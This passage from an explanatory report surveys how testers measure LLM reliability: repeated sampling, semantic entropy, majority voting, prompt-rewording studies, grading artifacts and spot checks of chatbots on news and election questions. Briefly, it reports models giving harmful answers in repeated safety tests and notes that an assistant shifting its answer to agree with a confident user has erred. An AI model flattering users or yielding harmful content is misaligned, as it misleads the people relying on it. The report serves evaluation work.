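The comparison does not support that conclusion as it stands. More repeats make an average more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it. The two scores also differ because the three-attempt score gives half credit to a response that doesn't clearly refuse, while the 100-attempt failure rate counts it as a full failure. Applying the half-credit rule to the 100-attempt results gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma, still well below the original scores. With 270 graded answers per model, chance alone would typically move a score by less than 0.02. Something other than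 the number of repeats, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two phases.

Broadwater's finding about individual prompts is sounder. For every model, fewer prompts passed all 100 attempts than passed the first three. Intermittent failures should produce this pattern, since a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three tests but only a 13% chance of passing 100. A tester who wants to know which prompts can produce a harmful answer therefore needs many repeats, though a few repeats of each prompt may be enough to estimate the average.

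The failure rates here also depend on what counts as a failure. When Broadwater counted only harmful content, the rates fell to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's other failures were incoherent text. Its overall failure rate dropped from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, so testing at temperature zero is not always the cautious choice.

### Using disagreement as a warning sign

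In all these experiments, the researchers had a standard for marking each answer. Users often have none, and would like to treat disagreement between attempts as a warning. Comparing the texts word for word is of little use, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy compares the meanings instead. The tester

1. asks the question several times, say ten, at a temperature above zero;
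2. groups the answers by meaning, using a language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other;
3. finds the share p_g of answers in each group g and computes the entropy, H = −Σ_g p_g ln p_g.

Suppose a tester asks an assistant ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1923. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten differed. The tester then checks the questions whose entropy exceeds some threshold.

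Entropy can be high even when every answer is correct. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" were both correct birthplaces for Feynman. Strictly applied, the rule that answers belong together only if each implies the other would put these in different groups, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first.

Kuhn and colleagues proposed the method in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They acknowledged that methods based on consistency have trouble with errors that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues measured the extent of this problem in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025).

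One study took wrong answers that four open models had given to science and trivia questions at temperature zero, and drew 15 more answers to each question at temperature 0.5. It classed an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original wrong answer, and as inconsistent if any did not. This is close to the distinction between stable and intermittent errors, but differs in two ways. Fifteen matching answers cannot prove that an error is perfectly stable, so the self-consistent group probably includes some intermittent errors. If a model is always wrong on a question but gives a different wrong answer each time, the error is classed as inconsistent, and the differences among the answers can reveal it.

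Tan and colleagues scored each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where it was below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

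A score below 0.5 means the method is worse than guessing. This happens because self-consistent errors have an entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so ranking answers by entropy makes the correct ones look more suspicious. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, but the drop was smaller. These methods included the probability the model assigned to its own text, its own judgment of whether the answer was true, and classifiers trained on its internal activity.

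Repeating a question is best at exposing errors that the model makes about half the time, and it cannot expose an error that the model always makes. Suppose a question has one plausible wrong answer, which the model gives with probability p, and a tester asks the question five times. The answers disagree at least once with probability 1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5, which is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when p is 1.

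### Do better models make more stable errors?

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. These models date from 2024, however, and they answered from memory without long reasoning.

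In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. On 77% of the GPQA results, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

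The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer less consistently, but its most common answer was right slightly more often. Ding also found that part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options rather than their content. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. The larger model was again more consistent, and the two were equally accurate.

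Agreement still correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test (rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59). An answer that a model repeats is more likely to be right than one it keeps changing, but on questions this hard it may still be wrong about half the time.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes errors more uniform. The study used Qwen3 models because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret, since models that reason usually also differ from others in training and size. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem from two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, then computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the smaller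 model, it rose from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA.

One possible explanation is that reasoning eliminates the easy errors and leaves harder problems behind. To test this, Althoubi looked only at problems that the model had got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning still made the errors more alike in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Many of the differences were uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that all nine were in the same direction.

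Reasoning also made errors much rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Users are therefore better off with reasoning on, but asking again is less likely to expose the errors that remain.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results in *Humanity's First Exam* fit this pattern, since almost all of its failures recurred on the same prompts. But Kelly and colleagues did not report whether the model repeated the same wrong answer each time. The other leading models had similar accuracy but a larger share of intermittent failures, so greater accuracy does not always bring the same increase in stability.

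*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in medicine, models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark performance. Similarly, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods meant to detect hallucinations detect inconsistency instead.

### Why voting can make things worse

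Many systems ask a model the same question several times and return the most common answer. This helps when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose instead that the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote of five attempts is then right only 32% of the time, and a vote of fifteen only 21%. Voting turns an intermittent error into a nearly stable one and hides the disagreement that could have warned the user.

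*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows that majority voting often lowers accuracy when small models answer hard questions. According to Althoubi's summary, it did so on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for one model and 66% for another. Althoubi also tested seven methods that gave more weight to answers that seemed more confident. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain majority vote.

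### Comparing different models

Repeating a question cannot reveal the errors a model makes consistently, so a natural next step is to ask another model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Suppose model A always gets the same 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B repeats five of those errors. Comparing their answers would flag the other 45, along with any questions that only B gets wrong. If there are 60 of those, the tester has to look up 105 answers to find 45 of A's errors. This is far less work than checking all 1,000, but it misses the five shared errors.

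Tan and colleagues also fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity to judge whether the answer was right. They did not ask the second model the question. With Llama3.1-70B as the second model, this raised the AUROC on one model's self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The method requires access to model internals, which commercial services generally do not provide.

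Other experiments found far more overlap between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

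The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors and counted how often another model shared them, so every question that the second model got right lowered the figure. The Colombian study included only models that got a question wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. Two models may therefore rarely fail on the same question but usually choose the same wrong option when they do. With a short list of options, some of these matches happen by chance, and one attractive wrong option can produce many more.

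Models from different companies can share errors too. In an exploratory check, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle, while the other three prompts in its family caused very few failures. Kelly and colleagues had checked that variant by hand and found it unambiguous.

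The design effect can also show how much is gained by asking different models instead of asking one model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and measured their errors. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model are therefore equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.91) ≈ 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from thirty different models would be equivalent to about 1.65. Switching models helps more than repeating the question, but averaging their answers removes little of the error because the models tend to err in the same direction.

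Choosing models for their differences brings only a small improvement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models selected for diversity with similar groups selected without regard to it. When both kinds of group answered the same number of questions, majority voting gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions in the diverse groups and 15.4 in the others. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the figures were 5.0 and 5.1, which is no clear difference.

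Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among one model's repeated answers. How much stronger depends on how often the models make the same errors on that kind of question, which a tester can learn only by checking a sample of the agreed answers against a reliable source.

### Certifying the most common answer

A tester who samples repeatedly also has to decide when to stop. If they check the count after every attempt and stop as soon as one answer seems far enough ahead, an early lucky streak will sometimes mislead them. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that limits this risk however the tester decides to stop. The tester names an answer in advance, and the rule certifies it once there is strong enough evidence that it is the model's most common answer.

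The central part of the rule works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and a fixed betting fraction, say one half. Each time the named answer appears the stake grows by half, and each time a particular rival appears it shrinks by half. Other answers leave it unchanged. After N_r appearances of the named answer and N_a of the rival, the stake is

(1.5)^(N_r) × (0.5)^(N_a).

If the rival is actually at least as common, the stake has no tendency to grow, and by a standard theorem the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process, and its value at any moment is an e-value. With 20 appearances against 5, the stake is about 104, which exceeds the 60 that CITE requires for an overall error limit of 5%. The threshold is 60 rather than 20 because CITE divides the 5% equally among three possible mistakes.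 Two of these concern a common answer that has not yet turned up, which the method must also rule out. Ota and colleagues combine several betting fractions because the best one depends on the true size of the lead.

The certificate limits the chance of misidentifying the answer the model gives most often. Ota and colleagues call this "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". The wider the gap between the most common answer and the runner-up, the fewer attempts the rule needs, so an error the model repeats consistently is among the quickest answers to certify. One of their motivating examples is a model that decides how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. A certificate would establish which urgency level the model assigns most often to a given patient. A clinician or some other outside source has to judge whether that level is medically right.

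## Experiments that reword the question

Repeated sampling tests only one wording of a question. An assistant may always answer that wording correctly and another incorrectly, and repeating the first will not reveal this. Testers reword the question to find such errors. A different answer indicates an error only if the new wording has the same meaning, so these experiments depend on which changes testers judge to preserve it.

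### Which changes should leave the answer alone

Researchers alter prompts in four ways. They can change the format, for example by labeling the options of a multiple-choice question 1, 2, 3 instead of A, B, C. They can paraphrase, replacing "When did the bridge open?" with "What is the opening date of the bridge?" They can change the tone or framing by adding that the matter is urgent, that the user is sure the bridge opened in 1930, or that the assistant is a famous historian. Finally, they can change the meaning, for example by asking when construction began.

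Paraphrasing a question or changing its format clearly should not change the correct answer, while changing its meaning can. Changes of tone and framing are less clear-cut. The year a bridge opened doesn't depend on what the user believes, so an assistant that changes its answer to agree with a confident user has made an error. But tone can also show what the user needs. Someone who writes in a panic about a swallowed battery should get a shorter answer, with the emergency number first, than someone who asks out of curiosity.

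The measured effect of a framing also depends heavily on how testers write it, so a single score for how easily a model gives way would partly reflect the tester's wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested how far assertive wording pushes models toward a target answer. The average effect was 30.4 percentage points, but the three versions of the wording gave 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. In a further test in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing the prompt reduced how often one small model chose the target from 70.8% to 4.2% of cases.

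### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

The safest way to keep a prompt's meaning fixed is to keep its wording and change only its layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar of prompt layouts that allows changes only to capitalization, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, so any two layouts it generates from the same original are equivalent.

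A paraphrase may change the answer to a question, so someone has to read it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-4o write paraphrases and asked three experts to rate them from 1 to 5, with some deliberately poor ones mixed in to anchor the scale. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. A language model checked 2,400 questions altered by typos, dropped words, or split or merged words, and found five that no longer had a reliable answer. This happens when the change affects a word that is essential to the question's logic, as in "greater than".

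Other definitions are stricter. Messing also requires the answer format and the amount of reasoning to stay the same. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers instructions given to a model judge, accepts typos, line breaks and synonyms as minor edits but treats a fully rephrased instruction as a new measuring instrument. Looser definitions allow larger changes, so they tend to produce higher sensitivity figures.

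### Early results on formatting

Sclar and colleagues tried ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models were mostly open ones from 2023, and each prompt included one or five solved examples. For each task the researchers computed the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity to layout.

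A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports similar effects for paraphrases in two experiments from 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and showed that rewording could change which model scored higher. The other experiment found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

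The spread between the best and worst scores is hard to compare across experiments because it grows with the number of wordings tried. If scores across wordings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 6 points with ten wordings and 10 points with a hundred.

Running a hundred wordings on a large benchmark is also expensive. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so a hundred templates would take 1.4 million runs. (A template is the text around the question, such as "Answer the following" and the layout of the options.) Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores from a small part of those runs. The tester tries each template on a few questions, spreading the runs evenly, and then fits the formula

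P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i measures how well template i works and β_j how hard question j is. If θ_i equals β_j, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if θ_i is larger by 1, it has a 73% chance. The fitted formula supplies estimates for the combinations that nobody ran. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates for the price of running about two templates in full. The very best and worst scores need more runs than the middle of the distribution.

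They then measured 15 open models on all 100 templates. The choice of template made fairly little difference to scores averaged over the 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, however, scores under the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points.

Chance could account for much of that gap. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions. Suppose a model gets 70% of them right, a third of the variance in its graded answers comes from wording, and each wording flips answers independently of the others. No template is then better than any other, but the expected gap between the best and worst of 100 is still more than 8 points. Polo and colleagues also found that, for most models, no single set of templates worked best across subjects, which fits this explanation.

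### Thousands of wordings per question

Most early experiments changed one thing at a time. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined five changes: 6 ways of labeling the options, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, 13 instructions, and either zero or five solved examples. This gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. The study ran 7,800 questions on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and published about 250 million outputs.

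Accuracy on the same 100 questions often varied by more than 10 points between versions of the prompt. At the extreme, the model OLMo scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. HellaSwag has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and a lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of 1%. One possible explanation is that the model preferred a certain position in the list. Some versions put the correct answer first, and a model that always picks the first option would get all of those right and the others wrong. When Habba and colleagues averaged over everything except the instruction, Mistral's accuracy differed by 8 points between instructions. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the sensitivity, but accuracy still varied by over 20 points on many datasets.

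A tester who wants to report an average over wordings needs to know how many to run. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a recipe:

1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the set of permitted rewordings.
3. Run a cheap reference model on 100 random rewordings. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n rewordings and see how far their mean and variance fall from those of all 100. Take the smallest n at which 95% of the subsets are within the margin.
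4. Run every model on n random rewordings and report the whole distribution of scores.

They used this method to compare five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The distributions often overlapped, so someone could have picked a prompt to favor one model or another. The number of rewordings needed varied by model and benchmark.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across rewordings, the average of 4 rewordings will be within a point of the true average 95% of the time. The same precision takes 35 rewordings when the standard deviation is 3 points, and 97 when it is 5. The recipe gives lower numbers when the variation is large, because it treats the 100 reference runs as the whole set of rewordings. For a standard deviation of 5 points it would stop at about 49, since a subset of that size contains nearly half of the reference runs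 and will usually have a similar average.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average performance are also more stable when the style changes. This is partly arithmetic, since the scores of a prompt that averages 98% have little room to vary.

### Separating wording from chance

If an assistant answers a question correctly and then gets a paraphrase wrong, it might also have failed a second attempt at the original wording. To distinguish the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between attempts, a tester has to run at least some of the wordings more than once, and most studies of prompt sensitivity do not do this.

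In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used 10 different prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran each prompt 100 times on each model, which produced 12,000 outputs. They counted the ideas and used an automated system to rate their originality.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
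|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For a user who has already chosen a model, the first row does not apply. Repeats then account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% of that in the number of ideas. A single run per prompt would therefore have been a reasonable guide to originality but a very poor guide to the number of ideas.

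The 36.4% share for prompts comes mainly from changes of framing and meaning, so it is not a measure of prompt sensitivity in the narrow sense. Five of the ten prompts used a deliberate strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or that it should avoid generic ideas. These change the request, and a model that responds to them is doing what the user asked. Another four made minor changes (a rewording, a formatting rule, a new order of the same information, and random spelling errors), and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's. A different mix of prompts would give different percentages, and a task with no correct answer cannot be used to measure how often rewording causes an error.

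The same control is useful in tests of honesty or flattery, where a model's behavior can vary a lot between runs of the same prompt. A tester can run the original prompt, say, twenty times and each variant several times, then check whether the variants differ from the original by more than the repeats differ from each other.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading. Many studies use likelihood scoring, which counts the permitted answer (A, B, C or D, for example) with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would write. Others search the model's text for an answer in one exact form and mark everything else wrong. With either method, a new prompt layout can lower a model's score even when the model would have given a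 correct answer in its own words. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for their main results and found even larger spreads with text matching.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers compared conventional grading with a model judge that was given the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 0.17, presumably a misprint for 0.017, because 12 scores with that standard deviation cannot differ by more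 than about 0.025.) The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A model judge isn't essential for this. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. A judge can also be sensitive to its own instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent judging prompts produced different majority verdicts on two or three of ten questions. But Hua and colleagues checked their judge against human graders, and the two closely agreed.

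That human check also shows that a model's answers to individual questions can change between right and wrong with the template, even when its average score is stable. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Over the six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same grade under every template. On the very hard GPQA Diamond questions, only 52% did, and on the other 48% Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others.

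Individual answers can flip without moving the average, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The spread and standard deviation of the scores are both zero here. Yet three of the five questions change grade depending on the wording, which matters a great deal to a user who asks question 2.

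### How half the variance can come from wording

Romanou and colleagues appear to contradict Hua and colleagues, concluding that meaning-preserving changes can account for up to half of a model's performance variance. These changes accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

This figure concerns individual grades, though, and not average scores. If a model answers a question correctly under a share r of the wordings, and its accuracy over all questions and wordings is R, the wording share is

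average of r(1 − r) / R(1 − R).

This is the same division of variance that Wang applies to repeated answers, with wordings in place of repeats. In the table above, r is 2/3 for three questions and 1 or 0 for the other two, so the average of r(1 − r) is 0.133. R is 0.6, so R(1 − R) is 0.24. The wording share is therefore 0.133/0.24, or 56% of the variance, even though the score is the same for every wording.

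The two papers can therefore both be right. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for the human grades they collected across the 12 templates for each benchmark. Converting these values to the formula above gives a wording share of between 19 and 30%, which allows a rough comparison on the same scale. Messing, who measured how much wording adds to the error of an average score, puts its share much lower, at under 0.5% in a safety test and 2.7% on MMLU.

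The papers also differ in how they changed the prompts. Hua and colleagues used 12 sensible templates. Romanou and colleagues' changes included typos, missing words, stray spaces, rows of quotation marks and added personas. The next table gives, for five of their eight models, the accuracy lost to the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, dropped words and spacing | Padding with extra characters | Added persona or other text | Paraphrase |
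|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases hardly affected the average score of any model except GPT-5, as Hua and colleagues would predict. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by tidying up the language. Most of the drop in scores came from changes that ordinary users would rarely make to the same extent. By default, the typo generator gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. The resulting prompts still had the same correct answer but would have been hard for a person to read.

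Some of the losses may also reflect rigid grading. The grader checked only the text inside a special tag, where models had to put their answer. When the prompts included solved examples, putting quotation marks around the text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 10.7%. Guessing would have scored more than 20%, so the model was probably often failing to give an answer the grader could read. On a programming test, the researchers split words in two, and models copied the split words into their code, which then would not run.

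Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so they acknowledge that their wording share includes any variation that identical runs would have shown, and is an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, where this variation should be small, but GPT-5 may have varied more.

Writing out its reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three of the most harmful changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, and padding disturbed the ranking most.

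The results from Hua and colleagues are somewhat reassuring for someone choosing between models by average score, provided the grader recognizes correct answers in any form and the prompts are well written, but not for someone who asks one question once. Romanou and colleagues show that the grade of an individual answer often depends on details of the prompt, especially when the text is messy. They do not show that wording causes half of a model's errors or that clean paraphrases change its score much. All the models tested are at least a year old, and the effects may be quite different in size for assistants in late 2026.

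### What rewording finds that repetition misses

Suppose an assistant always answers a question correctly in 80% of its natural wordings and always incorrectly in the other 20%. A tester who keeps repeating one of the good wordings will never see a failure. Trying ten randomly chosen wordings once each would expose the error 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). If the failures have nothing to do with wording, ten wordings are as likely to expose one as ten repeats. A tester with ten attempts to find an error on a particular question should therefore usually reword the question instead of repeating it.

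The tester should also draw the wordings at random from a wide range, or from real users' messages, because it is hard to guess which ones will cause errors. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which even strong open models did much worse under their worst wordings, which were often unpredictable. If an answer flips when the question is reworded, repeating both versions shows whether the wording caused the change. If the model answers the original correctly six times out of six and the paraphrase incorrectly six times out of six, the wording is almost certainly responsible. If it answers each correctly about half the time, the error is intermittent and could have appeared without the rewording.

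Rewording cannot expose an error that the assistant makes in every wording, as with question 5 in the table of flips. Habba and colleagues found questions that a model got wrong in all of the thousands of versions they tried. This is likely when the fault is in what the model has learned or in the source it consults. The assistant with the old swimming pool timetable will give the same wrong closing time whether the user writes "When does the pool close on Sunday?", "pool sunday hours" or a polite paragraph. A tester can find the error only by checking the current timetable.

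## Spot checks of deployed assistants

Broadcasters, fact-checkers, consumer groups and research institutes now test public chatbots by putting a list of questions to several of them and grading the answers against reliable sources. They rarely draw the questions at random from what people ask, so even a test with thousands of answers is usually a spot check.

### News questions

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organizers started with a long list of their audiences' top search questions. They kept the 30, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster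 asked every assistant every question in a new conversation, usually in the broadcaster's own language. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing and context, for added opinions, and for opinion presented as fact. They rated a problem as significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer, as when an inaccuracy could mislead the reader. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included answers that gave no source.

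The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says in its headline that this happens "45% of the time". This overstates the results, because an answer can report the news correctly and still fail for a missing link. The 45% is also an average over 30 chosen questions, weighting each assistant equally. Gemini's rate was 76% and the others' were between 30 and 37%, so the average without Gemini would be 34%. The choice of questions mattered just as much. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

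The test conditions also differed from everyday use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

The 2,709 answers are also less informative than 2,709 independent answers would be, because they cover only 30 questions. EBU and BBC list the six questions whose answers most often had significant issues other than sourcing (38 to 48% of answers) and the six whose answers had them least often (9 to 18%). Assuming the rates for the other 18 are spread evenly in between, the margin of error on the average would be about ±4 points, even if the 30 were a random sample of news questions. With 2,709 independent answers, it would be ±1.7 points.

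The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Some of this may be real improvement, but the test also changed. With so many partners, the organizers had to set the questions further in advance, so the second round was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle poorly. No newer round seems to have followed. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time of the test, so those figures don't show its current failure rate.

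### Election questions in difficult states

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested AI models' answers about voting in ten US states. The team chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and wrote 20 questions for each. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and the team consulted current and former election officials to keep them realistic. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims. In June 2026 the team put each question once in English and once in Spanish to six models that could search the web, which gave 2,400 answers.

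For the voter questions, the team compiled reference answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The worst errors could keep someone from voting. For example, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late.

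These percentages describe the ten chosen states. The researchers say their findings reflect higher-risk contexts and do not estimate typical performance nationwide. They also warn against reading small differences between models as exact, since each model answered each question only once. GPT-5.5 came first in English with 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash second with 84%, a lead of eight answers out of 150. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

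Comparing the two languages is safer, because the questions were the same in both. Translation is a form of prompt variation, since a deadline does not depend on the language of the question. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55% in Spanish, and all six models did worse. Most of the drop came from omissions. A voter asking in Spanish was more likely to get the correct basic rule without the deadline or exception needed to act on it.

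Several models made some of the same errors. Arizona voters have a few days after an election to confirm a signature that officials could not match. For 2026 the limit was five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. The shared error suggests a common cause, probably outdated web pages. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute it to a lack of easily found, up-to-date information. Repeating the question to one of these models would probably have produced the same wrong deadline.

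Answers also explained a Utah voting rule more often when the question asked about it directly. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 answers. Nine of these mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained that officials could check the signature instead. A tester who asks only direct questions will miss this omission. The difference is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the broader questions are not rewordings of the direct one.

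### The same 22 questions every day

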